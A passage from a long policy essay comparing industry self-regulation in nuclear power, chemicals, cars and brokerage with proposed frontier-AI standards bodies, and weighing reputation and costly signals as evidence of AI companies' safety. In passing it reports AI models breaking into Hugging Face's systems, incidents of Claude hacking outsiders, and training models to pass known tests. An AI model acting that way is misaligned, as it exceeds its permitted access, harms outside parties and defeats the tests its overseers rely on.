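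Safety improved a great deal. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. Plants also produced 88% of their maximum output in 2000, up from 56% in 1980. It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused, because the regulator tightened its own rules at the same time and no group of American utilities stayed outside INPO for comparison. INPO's inspections also failed to prevent one of the worst near misses since. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure.

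### Chemicals after Bhopal

In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked toxic gas that killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, and chemical companies in the United States expected much stricter laws. In 1988 their trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that had begun in Canada. Members had to endorse ten principles and work towards meeting six codes of practice on subjects such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning.

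Responsible Care resembled INPO on paper, but the companies graded their own progress, and the association expelled no member for breaking the codes in the programme's first decade. Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the programme's effect in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used public records of toxic emissions from about 3,600 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, between 1987 and 1996. They gave more weight to more toxic chemicals, estimated each plant's expected emissions from its size and line of business, and compared the estimate with what the plant actually emitted.

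They found that dirtier companies were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members also reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. One explanation is that a company with a bad record gains most from a respectable label and has little reason to change if nobody checks. Another is that the companies that joined faced costlier clean-ups for reasons unrelated to the programme.

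Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to separate these explanations in two studies published in 2013, using statistical methods meant to correct for the fact that companies chose whether to join. In the first study, they found that Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. In the second, they found that it reduced accidents by about three a year for every hundred plants, or roughly 70%.

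These results can both be true. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and reminds people of Bhopal, so a member has good reasons to prevent one even if its trade association never punishes it. Routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours, who often don't notice it. The same programme could therefore help companies prevent explosions, which they already wanted to do, while giving them cover for neglecting pollution controls they didn't want.

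### Cars

Ford promoted seat belts and padded dashboards in 1956, Chevrolet outsold it, and people in the industry concluded that safety didn't sell. Nine years later the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused carmakers of selling designs they knew to be dangerous. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and its president had to apologise before a Senate committee in 1966. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act later that year, and new cars had to have seat belts from the 1968 model year.

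The carmakers kept resisting. In 1971 Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca, then Ford's president, went to the White House to complain to President Nixon about safety rules, including one that would have led to airbags. The government delayed the rule, revived it in 1977 and dropped it in 1981. State Farm, a car insurer, then took the government to court. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled for the insurers, writing that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war" against the airbag. By 1990 Iacocca was running Chrysler and advertising its airbags, which made commercial sense now that the law favoured them and customers wanted them.

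Crash tests helped create this demand. The government began publishing results in the late 1970s, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, started its own frontal tests in 1995. Carmakers redesigned cars that did badly. The institute later found that drivers of cars with its top rating were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with its lowest rating.

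Some carmakers also designed their cars to do well in the specific crashes being tested. In 2012 the institute introduced a test in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Four years later it ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had done well on the driver's side, and only one would have earned the top rating. A company that strengthens only the tested side is responding rationally to the test, much as an AI company might train a model to refuse the requests that appear in a known test.

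American road deaths fell from 5.5 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1966 to about 1.3 in 2023. Better roads, better medicine and less drunk driving explain part of the decline, but government researchers estimate that vehicle safety technology saved over 600,000 lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts.

Unlike nuclear companies, carmakers did not fear that one company's safety failure could shut down the whole industry. If one company's car was dangerous, its rivals could hope to sell more of theirs. The law and the ratings worked without solidarity among the companies.

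### Stockbrokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. Congress laid the basis for it in 1938 by allowing brokers to form their own association under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that regulates financial markets. William O. Douglas, then chair of the SEC, compared the government's role to a shotgun kept behind the door, meaning that the government would hold its power in reserve.

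Firms that sell securities to the public generally have to belong to FINRA, which they fund. Thomas (2026) explains in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* how the arrangement limits their control. FINRA's board has twelve governors with no material business ties to a member firm and ten from the industry. The SEC has to approve FINRA's rules and can change or delete them. A member can appeal a penalty to the SEC and then to a federal court.

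FINRA protects customers' money, so its record is a poor guide to whether a similar body could prevent physical disasters. That record is also mixed. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and that about a third of those were repeat offenders. About half of the advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but other firms hired many of them. Neither FINRA nor the SEC caught Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme from inside a member firm, before he confessed to his sons in 2008.

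### Does financial pressure make companies less safe?

Two careful studies seem to disagree about this. In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), the economist Nancy Rose examined 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. She tested whether an airline's profit margin in one year predicted its accidents in the next, adjusting for how much and what kind of flying it did. Lower profit margins predicted more accidents and more minor safety incidents, particularly at the smaller airlines.

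Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) looked at American reactors after several states opened their electricity markets to competition. Utilities with regulated prices sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that earned whatever the market paid. Hausman compared how safety changed at the two groups of plants:

effect of a sale = change at plants that were sold − change at plants that were not

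For example, if yearly safety incidents fell from 10 to 6 at the plants that were sold and from 10 to 8 at the others, the estimated effect of the sales would be 2 fewer incidents a year. Hausman used data on unplanned shutdowns, fires, workers' exposure to radiation and similar measures, and found that safety did not get worse after the sales and improved on several measures. The plants that were sold also produced more electricity.

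The most likely explanation is that safety pays sooner at a nuclear plant than at an airline. A 1,000-megawatt reactor can sell 24,000 megawatt-hours a day, so at $40 per megawatt-hour, an unplanned shutdown costs its owner $960,000 a day in lost sales. A utility with regulated prices could often pass such losses on to its customers, but the new owners could not. An airline that postpones maintenance saves money immediately and will probably not have a crash that year.

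The studies also measure different kinds of pressure. Rose's airlines had low profits, whereas Hausman's new owners had a stronger incentive to seek profit but were not necessarily short of money. A company with a strong profit incentive can still invest in safety if it has enough money to wait for the benefit.

Hausman's result has an important limit, because her data consist of fairly common and mostly minor events. If each of 100 reactors had a 1 in 10,000 chance of melting down in a given year, one would expect a meltdown about once a century. If the sales doubled that risk, the expected rate would rise to about one every fifty years, and a decade or so of data would almost certainly not reveal the increase.

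Some AI safety work is like keeping a reactor running, because an unreliable model quickly loses customers. Guarding a model against theft or misuse is more like airline maintenance. Anthropic and OpenAI have plenty of cash for now, but if revenue stopped growing, Anthropic's $895 billion of spending commitments could put it in the same position as the financially weaker airlines Rose studied.

### When self-regulation works

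When an accident at one company also hurts its rivals, they have a reason to help pay for its safety, but that doesn't guarantee they will join a shared safety scheme. Suppose five companies each have a 2% chance of a serious accident every year. An accident costs the company responsible $3 billion and each of the others $2 billion in lost trust and tighter rules. If each company paid $50 million a year, a joint institute could inspect them all and halve each one's risk of an accident.

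| Effect on one company | Per year |
| --- | --- |
| Fewer accidents of its own (1% × $3 billion) | +$30 million |
| Fewer accidents at the other four (4 × 1% × $2 billion) | +$80 million |
| Cost of inspection | −$50 million |
| Total | +$60 million |

All five companies gain from the scheme. But a company that leaves while the others stay keeps the $80 million, saves $50 million and gives up $30 million, so it is $20 million better off than if it had stayed. This is the prisoner's dilemma again. In nuclear power, the joint insurer and the regulator made leaving expensive. A chemical company could in effect leave while remaining a member, because nobody outside the company checked whether it followed the codes.

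The example also shows why carmakers behaved differently. If a rival's accident brought the other four companies $2 billion in new customers instead of costing them that amount, the $80 million gain would become an $80 million loss, and none of them would want to pay to inspect the others.

Penalties only work if someone can detect failures, so inspection matters too. INPO's teams watched nuclear plant operators at work and learned far more than they would have from a written policy. It also helped that people could agree on how to measure success. Inspectors could count emergency shutdowns at nuclear plants, and testers could measure the forces on a crash-test dummy in the same way for every carmaker.

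So self-regulation has worked best where one company's failure hurts the whole industry, people from outside a company inspect it, performance is measurable, and someone with real power backs the inspectors. In the cases above, this was usually a government. Insurers helped in two of the four industries because they lose money when things go wrong.

### The cases that people remember

These four industries are famous, which makes them a biased sample. Imagine that a hundred industries try self-regulation and it works in twenty. If historians write about ten of the successes and only four of the failures, a reader will see a success rate of 71% when the true figure is 20%. The same bias could exaggerate the importance of disasters, because an industry that adopted good standards through routine committee meetings, without a disaster, is unlikely to have a book written about it.

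Holden Karnofsky, then at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy and later at Anthropic, tried to get a broader view by commissioning case studies of safety and social standards, with AI in mind. The public list has about forty, on subjects including fair-trade labels, drug testing in boxing, bank stress tests and the handling of dangerous germs. It isn't a random sample either, because studies of standards leave out industries that never wrote any. But several of its subjects don't fit the pattern of the famous cases.

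In 2004 the large payment card networks agreed on a common security standard for anyone who handles card data. No single catastrophe forced them to, and no government wrote the rules. They could impose the standard because shops need to accept cards, and a shop that ignores it can face charges through its bank or lose the ability to take cards. AI companies depend in a similar way on the suppliers of their chips and data centres, but several of these suppliers, including Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Nvidia, own shares in the companies they would have to discipline.

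The Apollo 11 mission shows that precautions against a hypothetical risk can give way to concern about a familiar one. NASA built an elaborate quarantine in case the astronauts brought back microbes from the Moon. But when the capsule landed in the Pacific, the recovery team opened the hatch at sea, which let out the air inside. They did this because hoisting the capsule onto a ship with the crew aboard carried a familiar danger.

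Ethics review of medical research shows that penalties can also be too strong. In 2001 a healthy volunteer died in a study at Johns Hopkins University, and the federal government briefly suspended nearly all federally funded human research there. Other universities then had good reason to be more careful, but they also had reason to add paperwork that protected the university and did little for participants. An AI standard with severe penalties could have the same effect if companies can satisfy it with documents.

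### How far AI resembles nuclear power

The frontier AI industry has two of the features that helped INPO. It consists of a few companies, and an accident at one can damage all of them, as the political reaction to the Hugging Face break-in showed.

But American utilities mostly had local monopolies when they founded INPO. An engineer from one utility could spend two weeks inside another's plant without learning anything that would help their employer take the other's customers. If engineers from OpenAI spent two weeks inside Anthropic, they might learn how to build a better model. An AI inspectorate therefore needs its own staff, or very strict limits on what visitors from rival companies can see.

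Safety is also harder to measure in AI than in nuclear power. Reactors change slowly, so INPO could compare similar pumps at dozens of plants over many years. Anthropic dropped some of its fixed tests partly because the tests could not establish whether a model was dangerous. A test that works this year may also be too easy for next year's models, and companies can train their models to pass any test whose contents they know.

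AI companies face a kind of foreign competition that American nuclear utilities did not. Anybody can download a Chinese model and run it, but no foreign company could sell a utility's customers power from an uninspected reactor. Insurers may also have less influence over AI companies. If they can't cover the damage from an AI disaster, as Anthropic has warned, they can't reward a company for reducing the risk.

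### Hassabis's proposal

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA. The industry would provide most of the body's money, and the federal government would oversee it. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough would count as a frontier model. At first, companies would voluntarily submit these models up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, any frontier model, American or foreign, would have to pass them before release in the United States. Hassabis also thought the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies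 if things became serious enough.

His plan deals with some of the differences between AI and nuclear power. He proposed updating the tests about every three months, which should help them keep up with rapid changes in AI. The companies would help design the tests at first, but the body would eventually write its own secret tests so that companies couldn't train for them. Judging frontier models by ability should also catch a dangerous model that needed little computing power, which the definition in California's law could miss.

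The plan has an important gap because its review, in the last 30 days before release, comes after a company has trained the model and probably used it internally for weeks or months. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, began in a test environment. Thomas would therefore have inspectors examine training as well, and test models that a company uses only internally.

Thomas also found that enforcement was the least developed part of the proposals so far. They covered what a model should achieve before release, but not who would check compliance or what would happen if a company disputed a result. He would separate the body's examiners from the people who write the tests. The body would impose lighter penalties itself, such as extra testing, and leave heavy fines and suspensions to a government supervisor.

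Thomas argues that the supervisor would also give the industry body a reason to keep writing rules. Once the body has written just enough to satisfy the law, it has no reason to write more unless the government can step in and write them itself. Douglas's shotgun was the same kind of threat. But the supervisor could also turn the body into a political tool, so Thomas wants only the board to have the power to remove its members. A private board would be more independent than a new agency, because a president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will.

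For foreign models, Thomas would put the duty on cloud providers and other businesses in America, which could offer a model only if it had passed the tests. He accepts that a determined person could still get hold of a model that hadn't passed, but expects the rule to cover most use by companies. The rule would not stop a Chinese developer from training a dangerous model for use in China.

Critics object to the industry's role in writing the rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues that people who might benefit from weak oversight "cannot write the rules that bind them". It wants mandatory standards, ultimately set by the government. Thomas replies that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same speed and expertise as a private body, but in practice it doesn't let civil servants earn the roughly $1 million a year that good AI engineers cost.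 His argument supports having a private body do the testing. It gives less support to putting companies on the board, since the body can hire expensive engineers without letting their former employers vote.

### The companies' own plan

Hassabis told Axios that he hoped the body would be working by the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Three days after his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop (cited in Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*).

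That effort stalled. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body, according to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026). *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese account of later reporting, adds that Jensen Huang of Nvidia also opposed the plan and that the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it got more involved.

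OpenAI confirmed in mid-September that it was already working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described the companies' plan for a body without government oversight, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

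| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | The companies' plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government supervisor | The SEC | Yes, with the agency left open | None |
| Who must take part | Nearly every firm that sells securities to the public | Nobody at first; later any company releasing a frontier model in the United States | Not settled |
| Who checks | FINRA's own examiners | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Outside auditors, and perhaps the body itself |
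| Penalty for failing | Fines, suspension or expulsion | At first none; later no American release | Not set out |

The companies removed the supervisor, the part of FINRA that does most to stop its members from controlling it. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the planned body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but that nobody had explained what enforcement powers it would have. Without such powers, it would look more like Responsible Care in the 1990s than like FINRA or INPO. Outside auditors would still be an improvement on Responsible Care, where companies graded themselves.

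Incomplete membership is another weakness. INPO included every nuclear utility in the country, but 李 reports that the companies did not expect to assess Meta or many open-source developers in the first round. In the example of the five companies, leaving was attractive because a company could still benefit from the others' precautions. If Meta stays outside the new body, it will have that advantage from the beginning.

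Some outsiders worry about the opposite, that the three companies would use the body to keep others out. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He didn't dispute the need for guardrails, but he objected to those companies writing them. A standard that requires expensive tests would burden a small developer more than Google, and companies that define a frontier model can choose a definition that suits them. To address this problem, FINRA has a board with an independent majority and a supervisor that can reject its rules. The companies' plan has no supervisor, and they have not said publicly who would sit on the board.

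Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, accepted that outside evaluation is essential but warned that evaluators "can't change companies' behavior" by themselves (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). She cited finance and aviation as industries where outside assessment had fallen short. She wanted agreed measurements, a way to tell outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix what the evaluators found.

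The companies could add some of this without waiting for Congress. They could agree by contract that a member that refuses an inspection loses its certificate, and large customers could refuse to buy from a company without one. Thomas suggests that the government could also make its purchases depend on approved standards. A binding agreement to withhold models would be harder because of antitrust law, and he thinks a full version of the scheme needs legislation. Until that legislation passes, the planned authority's power over a company will depend on how much the company would lose by leaving.

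## Reputation as evidence of how a company will behave

A company that left the planned standards authority would mainly lose some of its reputation. People use a company's reputation to predict its behavior, so they expect Anthropic to be careful if it has been careful before. Reputation is also an asset, because a company earns money from being trusted. An unscrupulous company may behave well for years to protect that asset, so its good record would not predict what it does once its reputation is worth less.

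### When a good name is worth protecting

The economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler asked in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981) why firms deliver quality that buyers can't check in advance and no court will enforce. Their answer was that buyers pay a little more than the product costs to make, and the firm keeps earning this premium only while it keeps its word. In a simple version of the argument, it does so as long as:

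one-off gain from breaking its word ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × yearly value of being trusted

Here δ is the weight the firm gives to next year relative to this year. Next year's trust counts for δ, the year after's for δ², and so on, for a total of δ/(1 − δ).

Suppose a firm earns 10 a year from being trusted and could gain 60 by breaking a promise. If its discount factor, δ, is 0.9, the future earnings it would lose are worth 90 today, so it keeps its word. If δ is 0.8, they are worth only 40, so it breaks the promise.

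The weight δ also depends on whether the firm expects trust to matter next year. Suppose a company's leaders are patient (δ = 0.95) but see a 15% chance each year that somebody wins the AI race permanently, after which nobody can punish the winner. Their effective δ falls to 0.95 × 0.85, or about 0.81, and the limit falls from 190 to 42. Growth in the value of trust has the opposite effect. At δ = 0.8, if trust is worth 10 next year and 10% more each year after that, the limit rises from 40 to about 67, which is high enough for the firm to keep the promise.

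Klein and Leffler assumed that every buyer hears about a breach. If half of all breaches stay secret, the limit of 90 becomes 45 and the firm cheats. This matters for AI companies because outsiders can't see most of what happens during training and internal use. A breach may also harm people who aren't customers, and they can't respond by taking their business elsewhere.

Losing trust hurts a company most when trust is what it sells. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen lost its American audit business within months in 2002, after its client Enron collapsed, because an audit is useless if nobody believes the auditor. AI companies mostly sell their models' abilities, so a customer who doubts a company's safety promises may still want its model.

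### How a name can outlast the people behind it

David Kreps's *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (1990) explains why a company may have reason to protect its name even if its present leaders will soon leave. Suppose an owner runs the firm above for one year and then retires. With δ at 0.9, a buyer would pay up to 90 for the intact name, so she does better by keeping the promise and selling than by taking the 60. Everyone in the company can leave without weakening this incentive. But it works only if the buyer can tell whether the promise was kept, because a company with a well-hidden breach sells for the full price.

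Kreps also considered situations that no contract foresees. Employees and partners need some idea of what the company will do in them, and he saw corporate culture as the principle the company applies and how it teaches that principle. Outsiders have to be able to tell whether the company followed the principle, so a company may benefit from keeping to a simple one even where an exception would give a better result. Anthropic's old promise to pause was fairly simple. Its present policy of weighing the case for safety against what rivals are doing may produce better decisions, but outsiders could rarely show that the company had broken it.

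A firm's reputation also depends partly on its industry's. In *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996), Jean Tirole analysed groups whose members have individual records that outsiders observe only imperfectly. Suppose being trusted is worth 10 a year to an AI company, and taking care costs it 3. If outsiders can distinguish its record from its rivals' 20% of the time, and otherwise judge it by the industry, care earns it 2, which is less than it costs. If they can do so half the time, care earns it 5 and is worth the cost. Tirole showed that distrust of a group can persist after the members who caused it have left, because newcomers who inherit a bad reputation gain little from behaving well.

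Something like this happened after four companies endorsed a possible pause in September 2026. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reported that hopes of quick action soon faded because few people trusted the industry. The investor Gavin Baker thought Amodei was surely sincere but noted that his proposals would also be good for his business. The distrust extended to outside evaluators. Many safety organisations employ former staff of the companies and use their models for free, and sceptics objected to METR because of its financial and personal ties. If people don't believe the inspectors, a careful company has no good way to show that it is more careful than the others.

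### Scoring the White House promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the records of the sixteen companies that accepted the White House's eight commitments of 2023. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company got a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised.

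The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The average there was 17%. Eleven companies scored zero, and the other five averaged about 54%.

A company that scored zero may still have guarded its models. Only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly, and a company that describes its defences may help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may keep their promises without showing it. They also point out that some of the sixteen companies barely develop models, so a promise to guard weights is hardly relevant to them.

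High scores can also be misleading, because a token programme can earn the same point as a thorough one, and a company may get credit for something it would have done anyway. The scores are a fair measure of how easily the public can check the companies' promises, but they don't reliably show whether the companies kept them.

### The Summer 2026 index

The Future of Life Institute's index covers more of what companies do. Its seven reviewers included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Sneha Revanur, who founded the advocacy group Encode. They received evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas, and graded each company from A to F in each area against an absolute standard. Each reviewer decided how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the grades but kept the individual ones confidential, so outsiders can't see how far the reviewers disagreed.

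| | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Information sharing | Existential safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B- | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | D- | F |

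Existential safety covers a company's strategy and research for preventing AI from threatening humanity as a whole. Every company did worse on it than on sharing information.

Meta's rise from sixth to fourth looks less impressive given that four companies had a D in winter, so small differences decided their order. The institute also lists a more detailed published framework as part of Meta's progress, but this may or may not have changed what Meta's engineers do. xAI's fall to an F is more significant, because the institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. But the institute also added two indicators between the editions, on safety incidents and military use, so some of the movement may come from those additions.

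The index still depends heavily on disclosure, because ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing and reviewers can grade the rest only on what they can see. Companies have less control over some of the evidence, such as outside safety tests of their models and their past treatment of whistleblowers. The institute concluded that stated commitments were "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

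### Do high scores predict good behaviour?

A few cases suggest caution in using a company's reputation to predict its behavior. OpenAI came first in Wang and colleagues' ranking, which used evidence up to December 2024. Four months after that cutoff, it added the clause that lets it relax its safeguards if a rival does. Anthropic led the index in winter 2025 and dropped its promise to pause in February. OpenAI had the top score for risk assessment in the summer index, and in July its models broke into Hugging Face's systems.

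The scores could still have value despite these cases. A company with weak promises has less to abandon, and a company that monitors its models well will discover more incidents than one that doesn't. OpenAI responded to the break-in by pausing some training, which a supporter of the scores could count as a success.

A proper test would record the scores on one date and compare them with how the companies behaved over the next few years, as judged by inspectors with equal access to all of them. Even that might not settle much, because with only nine companies, a correlation between the two rankings below about 0.7, on a scale from −1 to 1, could easily be luck.

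### What makes an act informative

Outsiders can also look at what a company has given up. A costly signal is an act that observers can treat as evidence of a quality because a company without that quality would lose too much by imitating it. Michael Spence developed the idea in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), where employers can infer ability from a degree because able students find it easier to get.

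Suppose that holding back a model for some months costs a company $1 billion in sales and earns it $600 million in goodwill. A company that cares only about money will release the model. A careful company that would pay $700 million to avoid the possible harm will hold it back, because the goodwill and the avoided harm are together worth $1.3 billion to it. If the goodwill rises to $1.2 billion, both companies will hold the model back, and a delay no longer distinguishes them. The public benefits from both delays, but its larger reward for caution makes a delay less useful for predicting how a company will behave.

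An expensive step is weak evidence that a company is careful if careless companies take it almost as often. Suppose careful companies take the step 80% of the time and careless ones 70%. An observer who was 50% confident that a company is careful should be only 53% confident after seeing it take the step.

### The dispute over Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accused it of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its pledges. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reported the organisers' complaints that Anthropic warned about self-improving AI while presenting its own work on it to investors as an advantage, had dropped its promise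 to pause, and had lobbied to weaken safety bills.

More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). A signature is uninformative if the signer would have opposed Anthropic whatever it did. That applies to leaders of PauseAI, which campaigns to stop frontier development, and to Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to advance as fast as possible. Igor Babuschkin co-founded a competitor, xAI. The economist Oliver Hart, who helped to develop the theory of amoral drift, is harder to place in either camp. But readers can check most of the charges without knowing who signed. For instance, the claim that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly" is wrong about the largest change, which the company announced and explained.

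One signatory, Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, thinks the reputation itself does harm. In *Anthropic delenda est*, she argues that Anthropic has popularised the premature idea that somebody can build superintelligence safely. If she is right, a good reputation, besides failing to restrain the company, makes other people less alarmed than they should be.

A month before the statement, Nathan Calvin of Encode listed nine grievances against Anthropic, and Amodei replied with nine things the company did for safety at a commercial cost. Mowshowitz set out both lists in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The next table applies the two questions to Amodei's list.

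| What Anthropic did | What it cost | Would a less careful company have done it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Backed SB 53 and other state laws | Political risk, but little extra work | Perhaps, because the laws burden less open rivals more |
| Blocked many biology questions | Some customers | Probably not as strictly |
| Held back its Mythos models from February to June | Part of its lead over rivals | Unclear |
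| Published an essay calling for stronger regulation | Some political goodwill | Yes, because an essay is cheap |
| Refused the Pentagon's terms | A contract worth up to $200 million, and more in threatened sales | Probably not |
| Supported limits on chip exports to China | Some political and commercial friction | Perhaps, because the limits hold back Chinese rivals |
| Refused to sell to companies under Chinese control | Several hundred million dollars | Perhaps, for the same reason |
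| Published long reports on its models and their risks | Staff time, and material for critics | In part, because the law now requires some of this |
| Gave stock to a public benefit fund | 5% of its stock | Perhaps, to win goodwill |

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is the best evidence on the list. The company knew the likely consequences, because the defence secretary had threatened to apply the supply-chain label and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply, as TechRadar's *We cannot in good conscience accede to their request* describes. OpenAI, facing a similar choice, made a deal. Still, the $200 million was only about a day's revenue for Anthropic by the third quarter, though it mattered more in February and the threat to Anthropic's other sales was much larger. Nonzero's *Dario Amodei isn’t the hero we need* gives Amodei great credit for not backing down,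 but warns readers not to rely on his company to prevent military misuse of AI.

The Mythos delay may have been more expensive. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had the models in February and at first gave them only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Amodei wrote that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". It is hard to say what a less careful company would have done. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a related model with more safeguards, and within days the Commerce Department ordered it suspended on national security grounds. A company that cared only about money might also have waited if it expected that reaction. Mowshowitz doesn't think any of the nine acts was a scheme, but he believes other considerations forced Anthropic into several of them.

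Refusing Chinese customers cost Anthropic real money, but it is better evidence of the company's view of China than of its willingness to hold back a dangerous model. Amodei's essay is the weakest evidence, because it asked for mandatory tests and for government power to stop dangerous models (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026)), which a company can request without giving anything up. In its share filing, Anthropic does warn investors of possible "political backlash" over its safety views (Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026)). That is some evidence that speaking out can hurt the company, though companies tend to list every risk they can think of in such filings.

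For Calvin's grievances the questions need turning round. A bad act is informative if a careful company would have avoided it.

| Grievance | What avoiding it would have cost | Would a more careful company have done it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A team designing its own chips | Some independence from suppliers | Yes, if it wanted to stay at the frontier |
| Computing deals worth $500 billion | Probably its place at the frontier | Only if it insisted on staying there |
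| Letting Claude lead 26% of AI development tasks | Speed | Only if it insisted on keeping up |
| Heavy spending on computing to speed up AI research | Speed | Only if it insisted on keeping up |
| Dropping the promise to pause | Nothing at first, and possibly a great deal later | Disputed |
| Writing a separate, weaker framework for legal compliance | Some legal risk | Perhaps, on its lawyers' advice |
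| Telling Congress that a misconfiguration best explained incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders | Embarrassment | Probably not |
| Remarking that "you can't do safety from second place" | Nothing | Perhaps, if it believed this |
| Circulating a draft bill that would override some state laws | Perhaps some influence in Congress | Disputed |

Amodei called the first four items ordinary business. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks Anthropic is worse than its rivals, because the rivals also buy computers and automate research, but it doesn't answer someone who thinks ordinary business at the frontier is the danger. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reported that research and development took most of the company's $8.9 billion computing bill in the first half of 2026, and serving customers took less than a third. Some of that research is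 about safety, so the figure only partly supports Calvin's fourth complaint.

Amodei defended the two changes to the company's frameworks and admitted that it could have handled the last three items better. The letter to Congress is the most damaging of these. Being candid would have caused Anthropic some embarrassment and perhaps a difficult hearing, which is minor compared with losing a lead over OpenAI. A company that behaves badly when it has a lot to lose may have done so only because the loss would have been too great, but that excuse is weaker when it has little to lose. Anthropic did later walk the letter back, which counts somewhat in its favour.

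Neither list is a fair sample, because each man chose his nine items to support his case. Amodei mostly showed that Anthropic gives up more than its competitors, while the critics deny that it gives up enough, so both can be right. People at the Future of Life Institute seem to think so. In July the institute ranked Anthropic first in its index, with a C+. In November the institute's chair, its president and one of the index's seven reviewers signed the statement that Anthropic is not a safe AI company.

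Even a convincing record of sacrifices may be weak evidence that a company would make much larger ones. A company that gave up a few hundred million dollars might not give up its place at the frontier. A critic quoted in *What could be more topical on the EAF* accepted that Anthropic has a strong internal culture but found it "very unclear what they would do when it matters most".

Anthropic's delay in November doesn't settle this either, because observers can't tell how much the company gave up. Press reports differed about what it had stopped. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in the general release of new advanced models, while Nolan described a delay in training the next one. Nolan also reported that Amodei wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build its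 successor. Anthropic is trying 14 days on its own. The difference gives a rough idea of how much restraint the company will accept while its rivals accept none.

### Boeing

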